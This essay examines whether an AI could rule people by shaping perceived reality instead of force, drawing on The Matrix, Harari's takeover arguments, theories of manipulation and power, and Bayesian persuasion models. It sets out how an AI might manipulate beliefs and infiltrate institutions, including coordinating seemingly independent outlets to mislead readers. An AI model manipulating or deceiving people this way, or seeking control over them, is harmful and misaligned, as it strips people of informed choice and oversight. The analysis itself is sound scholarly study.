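# Control through perceived reality: could an AI rule people more effectively by illusion than by force?

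## The argument, from The Matrix to present-day AI

Control through perceived reality means ruling people by shaping what they believe about the world, which they learn through their senses, memory, other people's word and the media. Force, by contrast, moves, confines, injures or kills people whatever they believe. Philosophers have imagined control through perceived reality since antiquity. Its best-known modern depiction is *The Matrix*, a 1999 science-fiction film by Lana and Lilly Wachowski in which intelligent machines keep humanity inside a simulated world. Since 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari has argued that a real AI could do something similar with language alone. If he is right, the fear of robot armies is misplaced, because an AI would not need them to control people.

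### What happens in the film

Thomas Anderson, a programmer whom other hackers know as Neo, lives in an unnamed city in what he believes is 1999. A rebel called Morpheus offers him two pills. If he takes the blue one, he will wake up in his own bed and believe whatever he wants; the red one will show him the truth. Neo takes the red pill and wakes in a pod of red fluid with cables running into his body. According to Library of Social Science's *The Matrix (1999)*, he struggles to get out, but his muscles have wasted away, and a robot that comes to investigate disconnects him and flushes him down a chute. Morpheus's crew pick him up.

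Morpheus then explains (Scraps from the Loft, *The Matrix (1999)*) that the year is close to 2199. Early in the twenty-first century, people created AI and went to war with it. They blackened the sky to cut the machines off from solar power, but they still lost. The machines now grow people in fields of pods and live off the energy of their bodies. Each captive's mind inhabits the Matrix, a simulation (a computer-generated world that responds to what the people in it do) of the late twentieth century. Morpheus sums up the purpose of the Matrix as "Control" and holds up a battery to show what the machines have turned people into. This would not work as a power source, because a body gives back less energy than its food contains, but it explains within the plot why the machines keep people alive.

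In The Matrix, the machines won a war and took possession of human bodies before they used illusion to control people. They still use force. Programs called Agents police the simulation and can take over anyone still connected to it, while killing machines called Sentinels hunt the rebels outside. The illusion keeps the captives quiet and even leads them to side with the machines. Morpheus warns Neo that most people in the Matrix are not ready to leave it, and that many are so dependent on it that they will fight to protect it.

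The machines' first illusion failed. While interrogating Morpheus, an Agent named Smith tells him that the first Matrix was a perfect world in which nobody suffered, but no one would accept the program and "entire crops were lost". Some blamed a programming language too limited to describe perfection. Smith thinks human beings define reality through misery, so their brains kept trying to wake up from a world without any. The machines then replaced the perfect world with a simulation of 1999.

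In the 2003 sequel, *The Matrix Reloaded*, the Architect, the program that designed the Matrix, describes a second failed version. According to The Matrix 101, a fan guide, this version put violence and death back in but still failed, until another program found that people needed a choice. Nearly everyone accepted the Matrix once they had one, even if they were aware of it only "at a near unconscious level", as r6.ca quotes the line. The few who still refuse find their way to Zion, the underground city of free humans. They think they are outside the system, but their rebellion is part of its design. The machines have let Zion grow and then destroyed it five times, each time allowing 23 people to start it again with no knowledge of what came before.

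Even the machines in The Matrix, which are wired directly into people's brains, cannot show them just anything. The simulated world has to be believable, which a perfect one was not, and people have to feel they had some say. A minority still rejects it, and the machines send an army against them as a last resort.

### Plato, Descartes and the older fear

The film draws on two philosophical stories. In Plato's allegory of the cave, people chained for life in front of a blank wall mistake the shadows on it for reality. In the seventeenth century, René Descartes supposed that a malicious demon might be producing everything he saw and heard. He was trying to find out what he could still be certain of, not writing about politics. The cave is closer to the film's pods because its prisoners are physically restrained as well as deceived. The demon needs no chains because it supplies everything its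 victim perceives.

### Harari's version: language is enough

Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) brought the idea into the debate about AI with *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, an essay published in the *New York Times* a few months after ChatGPT appeared. (Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of social media.) They contrast their scenario with the *Terminator* series, in which robots shoot people in the streets, and with *The Matrix*. That film, they write, assumed that an AI would first have to get physical control of human brains and wire them to a computer. They think an AI would need neither, because mastering language would be enough for it to hold people in "a Matrix-like world of illusions".

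Harari and colleagues argue that laws, money, gods and nations exist because people tell each other about them. This makes language the operating system of civilisation, and whoever masters it can influence everything built on it. People also seldom have direct access to reality. Their politics come from journalists' reports and friends' anecdotes, and their tastes from art and religion. Other humans have always shaped this view of the world, but an AI could now do so by exploiting the mind's biases and addictions with superhuman efficiency. It would hardly need force, because it could get humans to do any necessary shooting by telling them the right story. The result might be permanent, since people might never escape the illusions or even notice them.

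The essay's first example is social media. The AI that ranked people's feeds was primitive and wrote nothing itself, yet according to the essay it was enough to polarise societies and unravel democracy. How much of that damage the ranking did is disputed, but even if it did all of it, the example fits the argument badly. Harari himself has since pointed out that nobody told the algorithms to spread hatred. Their task was to keep users on the site, and outrage did that. The software disturbed what people believe, but no one was in charge of the outcome, which falls short of ruling people.

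In a companion essay of the same year, *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, Harari describes two ways a talking machine could come to shape a person's whole outlook. The first is intimacy. His example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who lost his job after publicly declaring in June 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient. Harari thinks the claim was probably false, but he finds it more significant that a chatbot could move someone to risk a lucrative career, and he asks what else it could move people to do. The second is convenience. People may come to put every question to a single AI adviser, an "oracle", and stop reading newspapers or searching for themselves, which would make it unnecessary to censor other sources.

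By autumn 2024 the emphasis had moved from illusions to institutions. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with the magazine *Noema*, Harari called the *Terminator* image completely misleading, because people look around, see no robots and become complacent. He argued that an AI doesn't need to build an army from scratch when people are installing it in banks, armies, courts and media companies that already have power. He compared it to a corporate lawyer, who would be helpless on the savannah but is stronger than any lion inside the legal system. This route to power differs from the curtain of illusions, because a bank's software that refuses someone a loan has power over that person without deceiving anybody. Harari's remark about dictators combines the two routes. Their subordinates, he said, have always known how to manipulate a paranoid leader. Where one person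 holds all the power, an AI would have to manage only that person's view of the world.

In the same interview, Harari gives his best reason for thinking that illusions take little effort to create. Finding out what happened in the Roman Empire takes years of studying Latin and archaeology, while making something up takes a minute. The truth is also complicated and often painful, and a fiction can be as simple and flattering as its author likes. Harari concludes that truth loses in an open competition unless institutions such as universities, newspapers and courts give it an advantage. He also calls "narrative warfare" the most potent kind of warfare because it can make the network holding a society together disintegrate, but being able to break up a society does not mean being able to govern it. He adds that a network that ignores reality completely will collapse. A state that gets the physics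 wrong, for example, will build a bomb that does not explode, however good its mythology.

In January 2026 he took the argument to the World Economic Forum in Davos, which published his talk as *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He described AI as an agent that can decide, invent, lie and manipulate, whereas earlier technologies were tools. He said humans took over the world mainly because words let them persuade thousands of strangers to cooperate, and that physical strength had little to do with it. Even an army needs people willing to join before it needs weapons. Now, he said, something else is learning to use words better than humans do, and soon most of the words in people's minds will originate in a machine. He made an exception for the feelings and wisdom that people cannot put into words. He illustrated how an invited helper can become a master with the old story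 of the Anglo-Saxon mercenaries whom a British king hired to fight the Picts and the Scots, and who then took the country. The story is a good warning about delegation but an odd choice for this argument, since its Anglo-Saxons took Britain by fighting.

### Complete and partial control

The term "Matrix-like" covers both complete and partial control of perception. In the film, the machines produce everything a person sees, hears, touches and tastes, including the other people in the room who might have raised doubts. Harari's AI controls only some of the channels through which people learn about the world, such as news, search results, images and conversation. Someone who got all their news from an AI would still feel hunger, see whether the shop had bread, and hear from a neighbour whose son had not come back from the war.

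The two kinds of control also serve different purposes. The machines in The Matrix need their captives only to stay asleep in the pods, where they do nothing in the real world. Harari's AI would need people to be awake and to act, by voting, buying, obeying orders and, if necessary, firing guns. It would have to steer their actions while they could still experience the real world directly.

### The argument in five premises

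Neither the film nor Harari's essays set the argument out in steps. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. People act on the world as they take it to be.
2. Whoever controls what reaches people largely controls that picture of the world.
3. An AI could gain such control.
4. Such control costs less, meets less resistance and lasts longer than force.
5. Many people would not leave a pleasant illusion.

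The conclusion is that an AI could rule people more effectively by illusion than by force. The first three premises show at most that it could rule them by illusion. Premise 4 is the main support for the comparison with force, and premise 5 mainly strengthens that support, because an illusion that people want to keep needs few guards. Without premise 5, the argument would be weaker but would still hold, since people who never discover an illusion don't have to decide whether to leave it.

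*The Matrix* makes all five premises vivid, which is easy to mistake for support. Premise 1 hardly needs a film. A driver who believes that a bridge is down takes another road, whether or not it is down. Premises 2 and 3 hold in the story only because the Wachowskis give the machines a cable into every brain, which lets them determine what people perceive. The film doesn't have to explain how anyone would build such a system or run it for billions of people at once.

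Premise 4 is also stipulated, and the plot partly undercuts it. The premise is about potency, or how well a kind of power works, which includes its reach, the resources it takes, the resistance it meets, how long it lasts and the risk of discovery. The audience never learns how the resources needed to run the Matrix compare with those needed to, say, keep the captives sedated. It does learn that two versions failed, that whole crops of captives died, and that the machines still keep an army. The Matrix is also especially vulnerable to discovery, whereas soldiers can work in plain sight. Neo's companions realise that they have walked into a trap because he sees the same black cat go by twice.

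The film supports premise 5 with a statistic and a character, both fictional. The statistic is about the Architect's test subjects, who accepted the program when they were barely aware of having a choice. That is very different from knowing about an illusion and deciding to stay. Only Cypher, who betrays the rest of the crew so that the machines will return him to the Matrix, knowingly chooses the illusion, and he insists on forgetting that he did.

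Harari's version is meant to replace stipulation with things that exist or soon could. This partly works for premise 3, since companies have built machines that talk and people do consult them. But premise 2 is close to certain only if the AI controls all of perception, and premise 3 is then science fiction. If control is partial, premise 3 is believable, but premise 2 is in doubt because people can check what they hear against everything the AI does not control. The argument therefore can't rely on the pods to support premise 2 and chatbots to support premise 3. A defender of the argument has to show that controlling only the channels an AI could really get is enough to govern what people do.

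The argument also assumes that the ruler has a use for human subjects. The machines in The Matrix keep people alive because they need human bodies, and Harari's AI works through people because people still run the banks and carry the guns. An AI that needed neither human bodies nor cooperation would have no obvious reason to maintain an illusion.

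## Force, coercion, persuasion, deception and manipulation

Premise 4 compares rule by illusion with rule by force, but neither term is clear enough yet for a comparison. Most of what people call rule by force is rule by threats, and a threat works only on someone who believes it.

Force works on people's bodies, whatever they believe or want, while coercion gets people to act by threatening them with something worse. Guards use force when they carry a prisoner to his cell and coercion when they raise a baton to make him walk there. Under the definitions of the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, which Lukes (2005) takes up in *Power*, coercion leaves the victim a choice between bad options, while force removes that choice.

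Persuasion means changing what people believe or do by communicating with them, honestly or not. Many philosophers reserve the word for honest argument and call the broader category "influence". Deception means intentionally causing people to hold false beliefs. It doesn't require a false statement, or any statement. Someone who leaves a light on when they go out, so that burglars will think the house is occupied, is practising deception. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, with or without false statements. A single act can belong to several of these categories.

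### Four hard cases

A jailer tells a prisoner that the cell door is locked. It isn't, but the prisoner believes him and stays. This is deception and not force, because nothing physical holds the prisoner, yet it confines him as well as a real lock would. Ruling by illusion is appealing for the same reason. But the lie lasts only until the prisoner tries the handle. It also depends on real locks elsewhere, since the prisoner believes the jailer only because cell doors are usually locked, while a hotel guest told the same thing would get up and check.

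Coercion depends on perceived reality, just as deception does. A robber who demands a wallet while pointing a toy gun both coerces and deceives his victim, who hands it over to avoid being shot. If the gun is real and loaded but the victim thinks it's a toy, the robber can still shoot him but can't use the gun to coerce him. Similarly, a tyrant's soldiers use force on the few people they arrest, and everyone else obeys because of what they believe the soldiers would do.

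The third case is a news feed that carries only true stories. Its editor picks out every crime in which the culprit belongs to a certain minority, and readers conclude that this minority commits most crimes. If the editor intended this, he has deceived them. Some readers may look up the statistics and correct the belief but stay frightened, because people judge a danger partly by how easily examples come to mind. The editor has still manipulated those readers. Selection alone can't be what makes this wrong, since any feed leaves out nearly everything that happened that day. If software picks the stories to keep readers on the site, as in Harari's example of social media, nobody intends a false belief, so it isn't deception. Whether it is manipulation depends on how manipulation is defined, which philosophers dispute.

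A friend praises a man's cooking and then asks him for a loan. If she means the praise and would have given it anyway, she has done nothing wrong. If she praises him because flattered people lend more readily, she is exploiting his vanity, even if the cooking is excellent. But he may know exactly why she is praising him, enjoy it, and lend her the money.

### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

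In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. They think a manipulated person generally isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it. This fits the way people feel played when they find out afterwards. Once people notice an influence, they can weigh it like any other consideration. On this view, the friend stops manipulating the cook as soon as the cook sees through her.

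An obvious objection to defining manipulation as hidden influence is that much of it happens in the open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure as examples. A parent whose teenager nags for a new phone is almost certain to notice the pressure, and knows exactly what the teenager wants. Defenders of the definition can reply that open pressure isn't manipulation. They can call it coercion if nobody could reasonably resist it, and say that a parent who could have resisted but gave in acted on a bad reason. This reply preserves the definition but excludes much of what people ordinarily call manipulation.

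The philosopher Michael Klenk has a rival account that does not require secrecy. On his view, manipulators choose a method because it works and don't care whether it shows their targets a good reason to comply. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk gives the example of people who share fake news to show which group they belong to, without caring whether it is true. He used to call this "carelessness", but the word suggested that manipulators are lazy, and many plan carefully. The account also covers software. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* points out that the influence of recommender systems and generative AI can be non-accidental even if nobody intends it, because these systems optimise for something. A feed that promotes stories because they hold attention would then be manipulative even if nobody meant it to be. The weakness of Klenk's account is its breadth.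 Someone who dresses up for a job interview gives the employer little real evidence of what they are like day to day, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it seems odd to call such cases manipulation.

Some philosophers have given up on a strict definition of manipulation. Shlomo Cohen treats it as a cluster of features, such as exploiting a weakness or lacking transparency, none of which is required in every case. Bachrach and Baratz, by contrast, classed it as a kind of force, because people who don't recognise a demand get no chance to refuse it. They had a point about how thorough the control can be, but if manipulation is a kind of force, we can't ask whether illusion controls people more effectively than force does.

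Exposure would end a would-be ruler's manipulation if manipulation has to be hidden, but if Klenk is right, it could continue in full view. Everyday experience gives this some support, since many people keep scrolling on their phones even as they complain that the phones are built to hook them. An illusion is more fragile than such a habit because it depends on a false belief.

### Lukes's three dimensions of power

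The political theorist Steven Lukes wanted to know how whole populations come to comply willingly. His short 1974 book, reissued in 2005 with two new chapters, is the best-known argument that shaping minds is the strongest kind of power. He reached this conclusion by first considering two narrower views of power.

In the 1950s Robert Dahl studied decisions on urban redevelopment, schools and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut. He counted whose proposals won and found that different people won on different issues, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. Dahl was studying what Lukes calls the first dimension of power, which is prevailing in an open conflict.

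Bachrach and Baratz objected that people also exercise power by keeping conflicts from reaching the point of decision. This is the second dimension, control of the agenda. Lukes's best example is Matthew Crenson's comparison of two neighbouring, equally polluted Indiana cities with similar populations. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, acted to clean up its air in 1949. Gary, which US Steel had built and dominated, did nothing until 1962. The company seldom intervened. For years its reputation kept the subject from coming up, and when activists did raise it, one of them recalled, executives would nod, agree that air pollution was terrible and do nothing for or against a clean-up. Dahl's method would have missed the company's influence because for years there was no open dispute over pollution.

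Bachrach and Baratz assumed that the losers have a grievance, even if nobody listens to it. Lukes thought that rulers could go further and prevent the grievance itself. People may accept their place because they can't imagine an alternative, think it natural, or believe God ordained it. He called this third dimension "the supreme and most insidious exercise of power". The loser of an open conflict may try again. People whose issue is kept off the agenda still know what they want and may force it on, as black residents of Baltimore did by rioting in the case that Bachrach and Baratz studied. People who want what the ruler wants don't resist in either way. In the 2005 introduction, Lukes wrote that power is most effective when it is least observable.

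This is a good argument about resistance and discovery, but Lukes never shows that shaping minds takes less effort than the alternatives or reaches more people. He even quotes a passage that suggests the opposite, in which the sociologist Barrington Moore wrote that passing a value system from one generation to the next involves beating people up, jailing them, bribing them, shooting them and sometimes teaching them sociology. If so, rulers have never had an easy way to shape minds without force. Harari is in effect predicting that a machine that can talk to everyone would change that.

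The political scientist Adam Przeworski doubts that such power could work on a large scale. He accepts that a few people may be deluded about their interests, but not that a whole society could be for long. He argues that workers consent to capitalism because they benefit from it, and that they would withdraw their consent if the benefits fell too far. Lukes agrees that this explains much of why unequal societies last, but not all of it.

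### Who decides what people's real interests are?

Suppose everyone in a village accepts the landlord's right to a third of the harvest. They may agree with the arrangement, or the landlord's family may have taught them to. To show that power is at work, Lukes needs evidence of what the villagers would otherwise have thought or done, and of how the landlord prevented it. Such evidence can be very hard to find, but in Gary it was fairly easy. People would rather not breathe poison if avoiding it won't put them out of work, and East Chicago showed what similar people did where no single company dominated.

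The political scientist Nelson Polsby warned that an analyst who claims to know a class's real interests can accuse its members of false consciousness whenever they disagree with him. Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power part 5* (2013) raises a related problem. If interests are what people would want under other conditions, an observer has to say what they would want.

Lukes answered that people must decide for themselves what their real interests are, by choosing in conditions where the ruler's power doesn't reach them. Researchers can look for moments that come close to those conditions. His examples were the Czechs in 1968, when the communist state briefly relaxed its controls, and India's Untouchables, large numbers of whom converted to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, which promised them equality. This evidence helps to show that an apparent consensus was not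 real, but it raises a problem for the claim that rulers can shape what people want, because people who leave at the first opportunity may never have believed in the system.

In 2005 Lukes wrote that he had been wrong to define power as affecting people against their interests, because the powerful sometimes serve other people's interests, and because power is a capacity that its holder may never need to use. He also conceded that he had treated people as if each had a single set of interests, when everyone has many and they conflict. He rejected the Marxist habit of assigning interests to people according to their class. He thought the most promising standard was the work of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum on what any human being needs to live a fully human life, though he expected people to keep disagreeing about it.

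The argument about AI does not depend on settling most of this dispute. Showing that an AI ruled people by illusion would require showing that they would have acted differently without the illusion. Their real interests matter only in judging whether the AI wronged them.

### Scott's evidence that the ruled are pretending

The political scientist and anthropologist James Scott doubted that most subject peoples had ever believed their rulers' story. Scott (1990), *Domination and the arts of resistance*, opens with an Ethiopian proverb about a wise peasant who bows deeply to a passing lord and silently farts. The book contrasts the deference that slaves, serfs, Untouchables and prisoners perform in front of the powerful with the "hidden transcript" of what they say among themselves in slave quarters, taverns and secret religious meetings, which is full of mockery and dreams of revenge.

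Scott rejected two versions of the idea that ideology keeps people in their place. The stronger version is that people come to believe in the values that justify their subordination, and the weaker is that they merely think it inevitable. He argued against the weaker version by pointing out that slaves and peasants have rebelled fairly often and almost always lost, so if they misjudged their situation, they were too hopeful rather than too resigned.

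Lukes made several replies. Scott took his evidence mainly from slavery, serfdom and other openly coercive systems, and he thought that heavy coercion "inoculates" people against willing compliance. Milder and less visible kinds of rule, including a pleasant illusion, might win more real consent. Scott also admitted that public behaviour alone can't reveal how much deference is prudence and how much is belief, yet his rule was to interpret it as tactics. People may also combine the two. The same person can mock the lord in the evening and still think lordship natural, and someone who pretends for long enough may come to believe. Scott accepted that John Gaventa's study of Appalachian miners supports both versions of the theory he attacked. Lukes also pointed out that the proverb describes only wise peasants, not unwise ones.

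These replies show that Scott did not refute the third dimension, but they leave open how common it is. Like the scholars, a ruler who sees everybody bowing can't tell whether people believe or are only acting. Modern autocracies that govern by managing information face the same difficulty.

Scott allowed that people might come to accept their own subordination if they had some prospect of rising, or if they had nowhere to talk freely, as in a few prisons, thought-reform camps and psychiatric wards. Complete control of perception would create the second condition, since the machines in *The Matrix* could in principle supply the other side of every conversation. An AI that controlled only news and search would still leave people places to talk freely, such as taverns, but one that listened in on most private conversations, or took part in them, would come closer to Scott's second condition.

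### Rulers, guards and machines

Long before Lukes, two writers argued that rulers must govern through belief. Étienne de La Boétie asked in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* (written in about 1552–53 and published posthumously in 1576) why millions obey one man who has no more hands than they do. He answered that they largely enslave themselves, so they could bring a tyrant down without violence by refusing to serve. He thought force matters mainly at the start. The first generation submits because it has to, and its descendants obey willingly because they have known nothing else. He added that people also obey because they profit from the tyranny. Half a dozen have the tyrant's ear, several hundred do well under them, and several thousand more do well under those.

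About two centuries later David Hume began *Of the First Principles of Government* with the same puzzle. He argued that force is always on the side of the governed, because there are more of them, so the governors "have nothing to support them but opinion". He applied this even to military despotisms. A sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own soldiers by what they believed. In the twentieth century Hannah Arendt made a similar point about slavery. The slaves outnumbered their masters, who in her view ruled through solidarity with one another rather than superior weapons.

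Guards can pretend, just as peasants can. Scott later said in The Conversation's interview *When the revolution becomes the state it becomes my enemy again* that hidden transcripts exist in every layer of a group. A ruler who depends on human guards therefore depends on opinions he can't see.

Machine soldiers would remove that problem. They would have no grievances and no relatives among the protesters, and nobody could talk them into changing sides. If people still built and repaired the machines and ran the power stations, a ruler would need those workers to keep working, and La Boétie's advice to stop serving would still apply. But it would be harder to follow, because strikers could not win over the guards. If machines did that work too, Hume's premise would be false, because force would be on the side of the governors.

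Hume's argument is probably the best reason to think that an AI would have to rule through opinion, but it holds only while the AI needs people to fight or work for it, which is a problem for Harari.

### Five measures of potency

For a ruler who could use either force or illusion, one may work better on some of the five measures (reach, cost, resistance, risk of discovery and duration) and worse on others. Reach covers both how many people a kind of power affects and how much of their behavior it affects.

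A government that wants to keep a city of a million people indoors can put soldiers on the streets with orders to drag people home, or it can falsely announce that a chemical plant is leaking poisonous gas.

For one night, the announcement is better on most counts. It costs almost nothing and reaches every phone in the city within minutes, while the soldiers can cover only the streets they stand in. The soldiers would also provoke anger and perhaps a riot, whereas people who think the government is protecting them shut their own windows and scold neighbours who go out.

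Force is far less vulnerable to discovery than deception because it doesn't depend on a secret. Soldiers can stop people from going out even if they believe nothing the government says. If the government instead lies that it is unsafe to go out, the lie can be exposed by anyone who didn't hear it, didn't believe it or had to go out anyway, and who came home healthy.

Force can also last longer in this example, while the deception becomes harder to sustain. The government can keep soldiers in place for as long as it can pay, feed and trust them. To keep up the story about the gas for a month, it would have to fake sensor readings, silence the plant's engineers and explain why the hospitals were empty, and each step would let more people in on the truth. After that, even a true warning would be less likely to keep people indoors. The government might do best to combine the two methods by posting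 a few soldiers in gas masks around the plant. This would take far fewer soldiers than occupying the city, and the masks would make the story easier to believe.

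## How much control over action does control over information give? A formal model

The false gas warning keeps people indoors because they believe the government. People who knew that the government would say anything to keep them at home might go out anyway. So how much control over action a ruler gains by controlling information depends partly on what people know about the source. Economists have modeled the hardest case for a would-be ruler, in which people know that the source wants to steer them and know exactly how it produces its information.

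The model comes from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). "Bayesian" refers to Bayes's rule, the formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. Their main example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and both the prosecutor and the judge know this. The judge wants the right verdict and thinks convicting an innocent person is as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely. (At exactly 50% she is indifferent and, by assumption, convicts.) The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty.

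The prosecutor can't lie about what he finds, because the law makes him report the full result of his investigation. But he designs the investigation by deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert witness. The judge knows what he decided.

If he investigates nothing, she knows only that 30% of defendants are guilty, so she acquits everyone. If his investigation always finds the truth, she convicts the 30 guilty defendants.

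The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less accurate test. Suppose it flags all 30 guilty defendants as guilty, along with 10 innocent ones. A flagged defendant is then 75% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 40. Since she would convict at 50%, the prosecutor can choose a test that flags even more innocent people, up to 30 of the 70, at which point they make up half of everyone flagged. The judge now convicts 60 people, knowing that half of them are innocent and that the prosecutor chose the test to get convictions.

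No design can get him more than 60 convictions. At least half of the people she convicts must be guilty, or she wouldn't convict them, and only 30 people are guilty.

The judge gets 70 verdicts right, convicting 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 innocent ones. She would also have got 70 right by acquitting everybody without seeing any evidence. The prosecutor's investigation gets him twice as many convictions as an honest one would, but leaves her no better or worse off than if she had no evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms people in real life, those people are probably not reasoning as well as this judge.

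### Why beliefs have to average out

The judge hears a report of guilt 60% of the time, and then thinks the defendant is 50% likely to be guilty. The other 40% of the time, she hears a report of innocence and is certain that he is innocent. Her average belief is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the same as her belief at the start.

This holds for every investigation, as long as the judge understands how it works. An investigation that could make her more confident of guilt must also be able to make her less confident, and the two possibilities balance out on average. The prosecutor can spread out her possible beliefs, but their average must equal her initial belief. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that this is the only limit on him, because for any spread of beliefs with that average, there is an investigation that produces it.

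Suppose that, in a yes-or-no case like this one, someone starts out thinking a claim has probability p and acts only when it reaches some higher probability q. The limit then implies that the best-designed evidence gets them to act with probability p/q. For the judge that is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. If only 1% of defendants were guilty, the prosecutor could get her to convict no more than 2%. Control over evidence therefore gives a ruler much more power over people who are already half inclined to do what the ruler wants than over people who start out almost sure that they shouldn't.

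Kamenica and Gentzkow also showed that the prosecutor could not gain more from any other way of communicating with this judge, and might gain much less. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) considers the same example without the duty to report honestly. The prosecutor would then claim guilt whatever he found, so the judge would ignore him and acquit everyone. All the prosecutor's influence comes from the law that stops him from lying. A ruler who can broadcast anything he likes needs something else to make people believe him, such as a reputation too valuable to lose.

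### Mistakes that remove the limit

The limit holds only for people who know how their evidence was produced. Suppose the judge thinks the investigation always finds the truth, when the prosecutor actually reports guilt every time. She will be certain of guilt in every case and convict all 100 defendants. Her estimate of the probability of guilt averages 100%, although only 30% of defendants are guilty. This one false belief gives the prosecutor complete control of her verdicts.

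She could also lose the protection through a subtler mistake, by judging each source correctly but wrongly assuming that her sources are independent of one another. *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* (Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, 2022) proves that someone who secretly coordinates enough sources can bring a person who makes this mistake as close as they like to any belief, almost every time.

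In one of their examples, ten sources each give the right answer 60% of the time. The sources could be news outlets with one owner, all reporting on whether a bank is sound. Their reader starts out thinking it equally likely either way. When the bank is sound, the owner has all ten outlets say so a third of the time. The rest of the time, four say it is sound and six say it isn't. When the bank is unsound, he does the reverse. Each outlet is still right 60% of the time, so checking its record would reveal nothing odd. But the reader treats the reports as independent, so a six-to-four majority leaves her more than two-thirds sure of the wrong answer. The owner fools her two-thirds of the time, compared with one-third if he had a single outlet. A reader who knew his method could work out the truth every time from the same ten reports.

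Levy and colleagues call this a worst case because the reader in their model never suspects coordination. The case is still relevant to Harari's argument, since a single AI could write for many outlets or speak through many advisers who seem separate.

The prosecutor gains less from other mistakes. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) considers people who move only part of the way from their old belief to the one that the evidence supports. If the judge moves halfway, a report has to make guilt 70% likely before she will reach 50%, so the prosecutor can get convictions in at most 43% of cases with one report, instead of the 60% he could get if she followed Bayes's rule. But no report ever makes her certain of innocence, so if the first one fails, he can try again. He therefore gains by splitting his evidence into several reports, which wouldn't help him with a judge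 who followed Bayes's rule. Azrieli and Das show that his power over her still stays limited however many reports he sends.

### Distrust, outside evidence and rivals

The judge who wrongly trusts the prosecutor may detect the deception by counting his reports of guilt. She knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, so the chance that an honest investigation would report guilt ten times in a row is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 170,000. To avoid detection this way, the prosecutor has to keep his reports of guilt close to 30%. He then gets no more convictions than an honest investigation would, though he can choose who is convicted. That might be enough for a ruler who wants to get rid of a few particular people, but not for one who needs most of the population to act on a falsehood.

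Independent evidence makes the prosecutor's job harder even if he never lies. Under his best design, the judge convicts when she thinks the chance of guilt is exactly 50%, so a little more evidence can change her verdict. Suppose she has her own check, which is right 80% of the time whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. Using it alone, she would convict 38% of defendants. The prosecutor does best by sorting defendants into a small group who are 80% likely to be guilty, whom she convicts regardless of her check, and a large group who are 20% likely to be guilty, whom she convicts only if her check indicates guilt. This raises convictions to about 43%, so his evidence adds only about five percentage points, whereas it raised convictions from zero to 60% when she had no check.

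The prosecutor also has to know what the judge wants. *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) points out that the standard model assumes he knows this exactly, although real persuaders are often unsure. If the judge needed to be 55% sure of guilt to convict, the design meant to convict 60 people would convict nobody. A cautious prosecutor would aim for a higher level of certainty and accept fewer convictions. An AI that knew each person well could use a smaller margin of safety, which is one way it might outdo human propagandists.

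A rival can remove the prosecutor's advantage completely. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) adds a defence attorney who always wants an acquittal. If the prosecutor's test flags 30 guilty and 30 innocent people, the attorney can run another test that tells them apart, and the innocent go free. If the judge acquits people while still in doubt, the prosecutor has a reason to test further. The testing continues until she knows the truth, and convictions fall to 30%. This works because each side can add to what the judge knows without being able to remove what the other has told her.

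The result depends on the strong assumptions that tests are free, that either side can run any test it likes, and that neither can obscure the other's evidence with useless messages. The rivals' interests must also conflict. In a variation on the trial, the only question is whether the CIA got a confession legally or by torture, and both attorneys want to keep the answer from terrorists. If they care enough about keeping it secret, neither reveals anything. Several competing AI systems would therefore be a poor safeguard on any subject where they, or their owners, all wanted to withhold the truth.

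*Competition in Persuasion An Experiment* (2021) found in a laboratory test that adding a second sender gave the receiver more information and higher payoffs. The two senders still withheld some information, though the theory predicted that they would reveal everything.

### Adding a threat

Kamenica and Gentzkow separate persuasion, which changes what people believe, from incentives, which change what an action is worth to them. They count coercion as an incentive and leave it out. Adding a threat to their example takes one more number, but the calculation that follows is not in their paper.

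The judge gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, as before, but she now loses t whenever she acquits, perhaps through a cut in her salary. If the probability of guilt is p, convicting is worth p to her and acquitting is worth 1 − p − t, so she convicts when p is at least (1 − t)/2. Under the best-designed investigation, she convicts a share of defendants equal to the 30% divided by this threshold, which is 0.6/(1 − t), up to 100%.

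| Loss for acquitting (t) | Probability of guilt she needs | Convictions, no investigation | Convictions, honest full investigation | Convictions, best-designed investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 30% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 0% | 30% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 30% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A threat of 0.2 has no effect by itself. The judge still acquits everyone if there is no investigation and convicts only the guilty if there is an honest one. But the threat raises the conviction rate under designed evidence from 60% to 75%, because she will convict on weaker evidence. With a threat of 0.4, she convicts everyone if she has no evidence, but only the guilty 30% if she knows the truth. Getting her to convict people she knows are innocent takes a threat of 1, two and a half times as large.

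This matters for premise 4, which treats illusion and force as alternatives and compares their potency. A ruler with access to both threats and information would usually want both. The table can't show which takes fewer resources, because the model doesn't include the resources that either requires.
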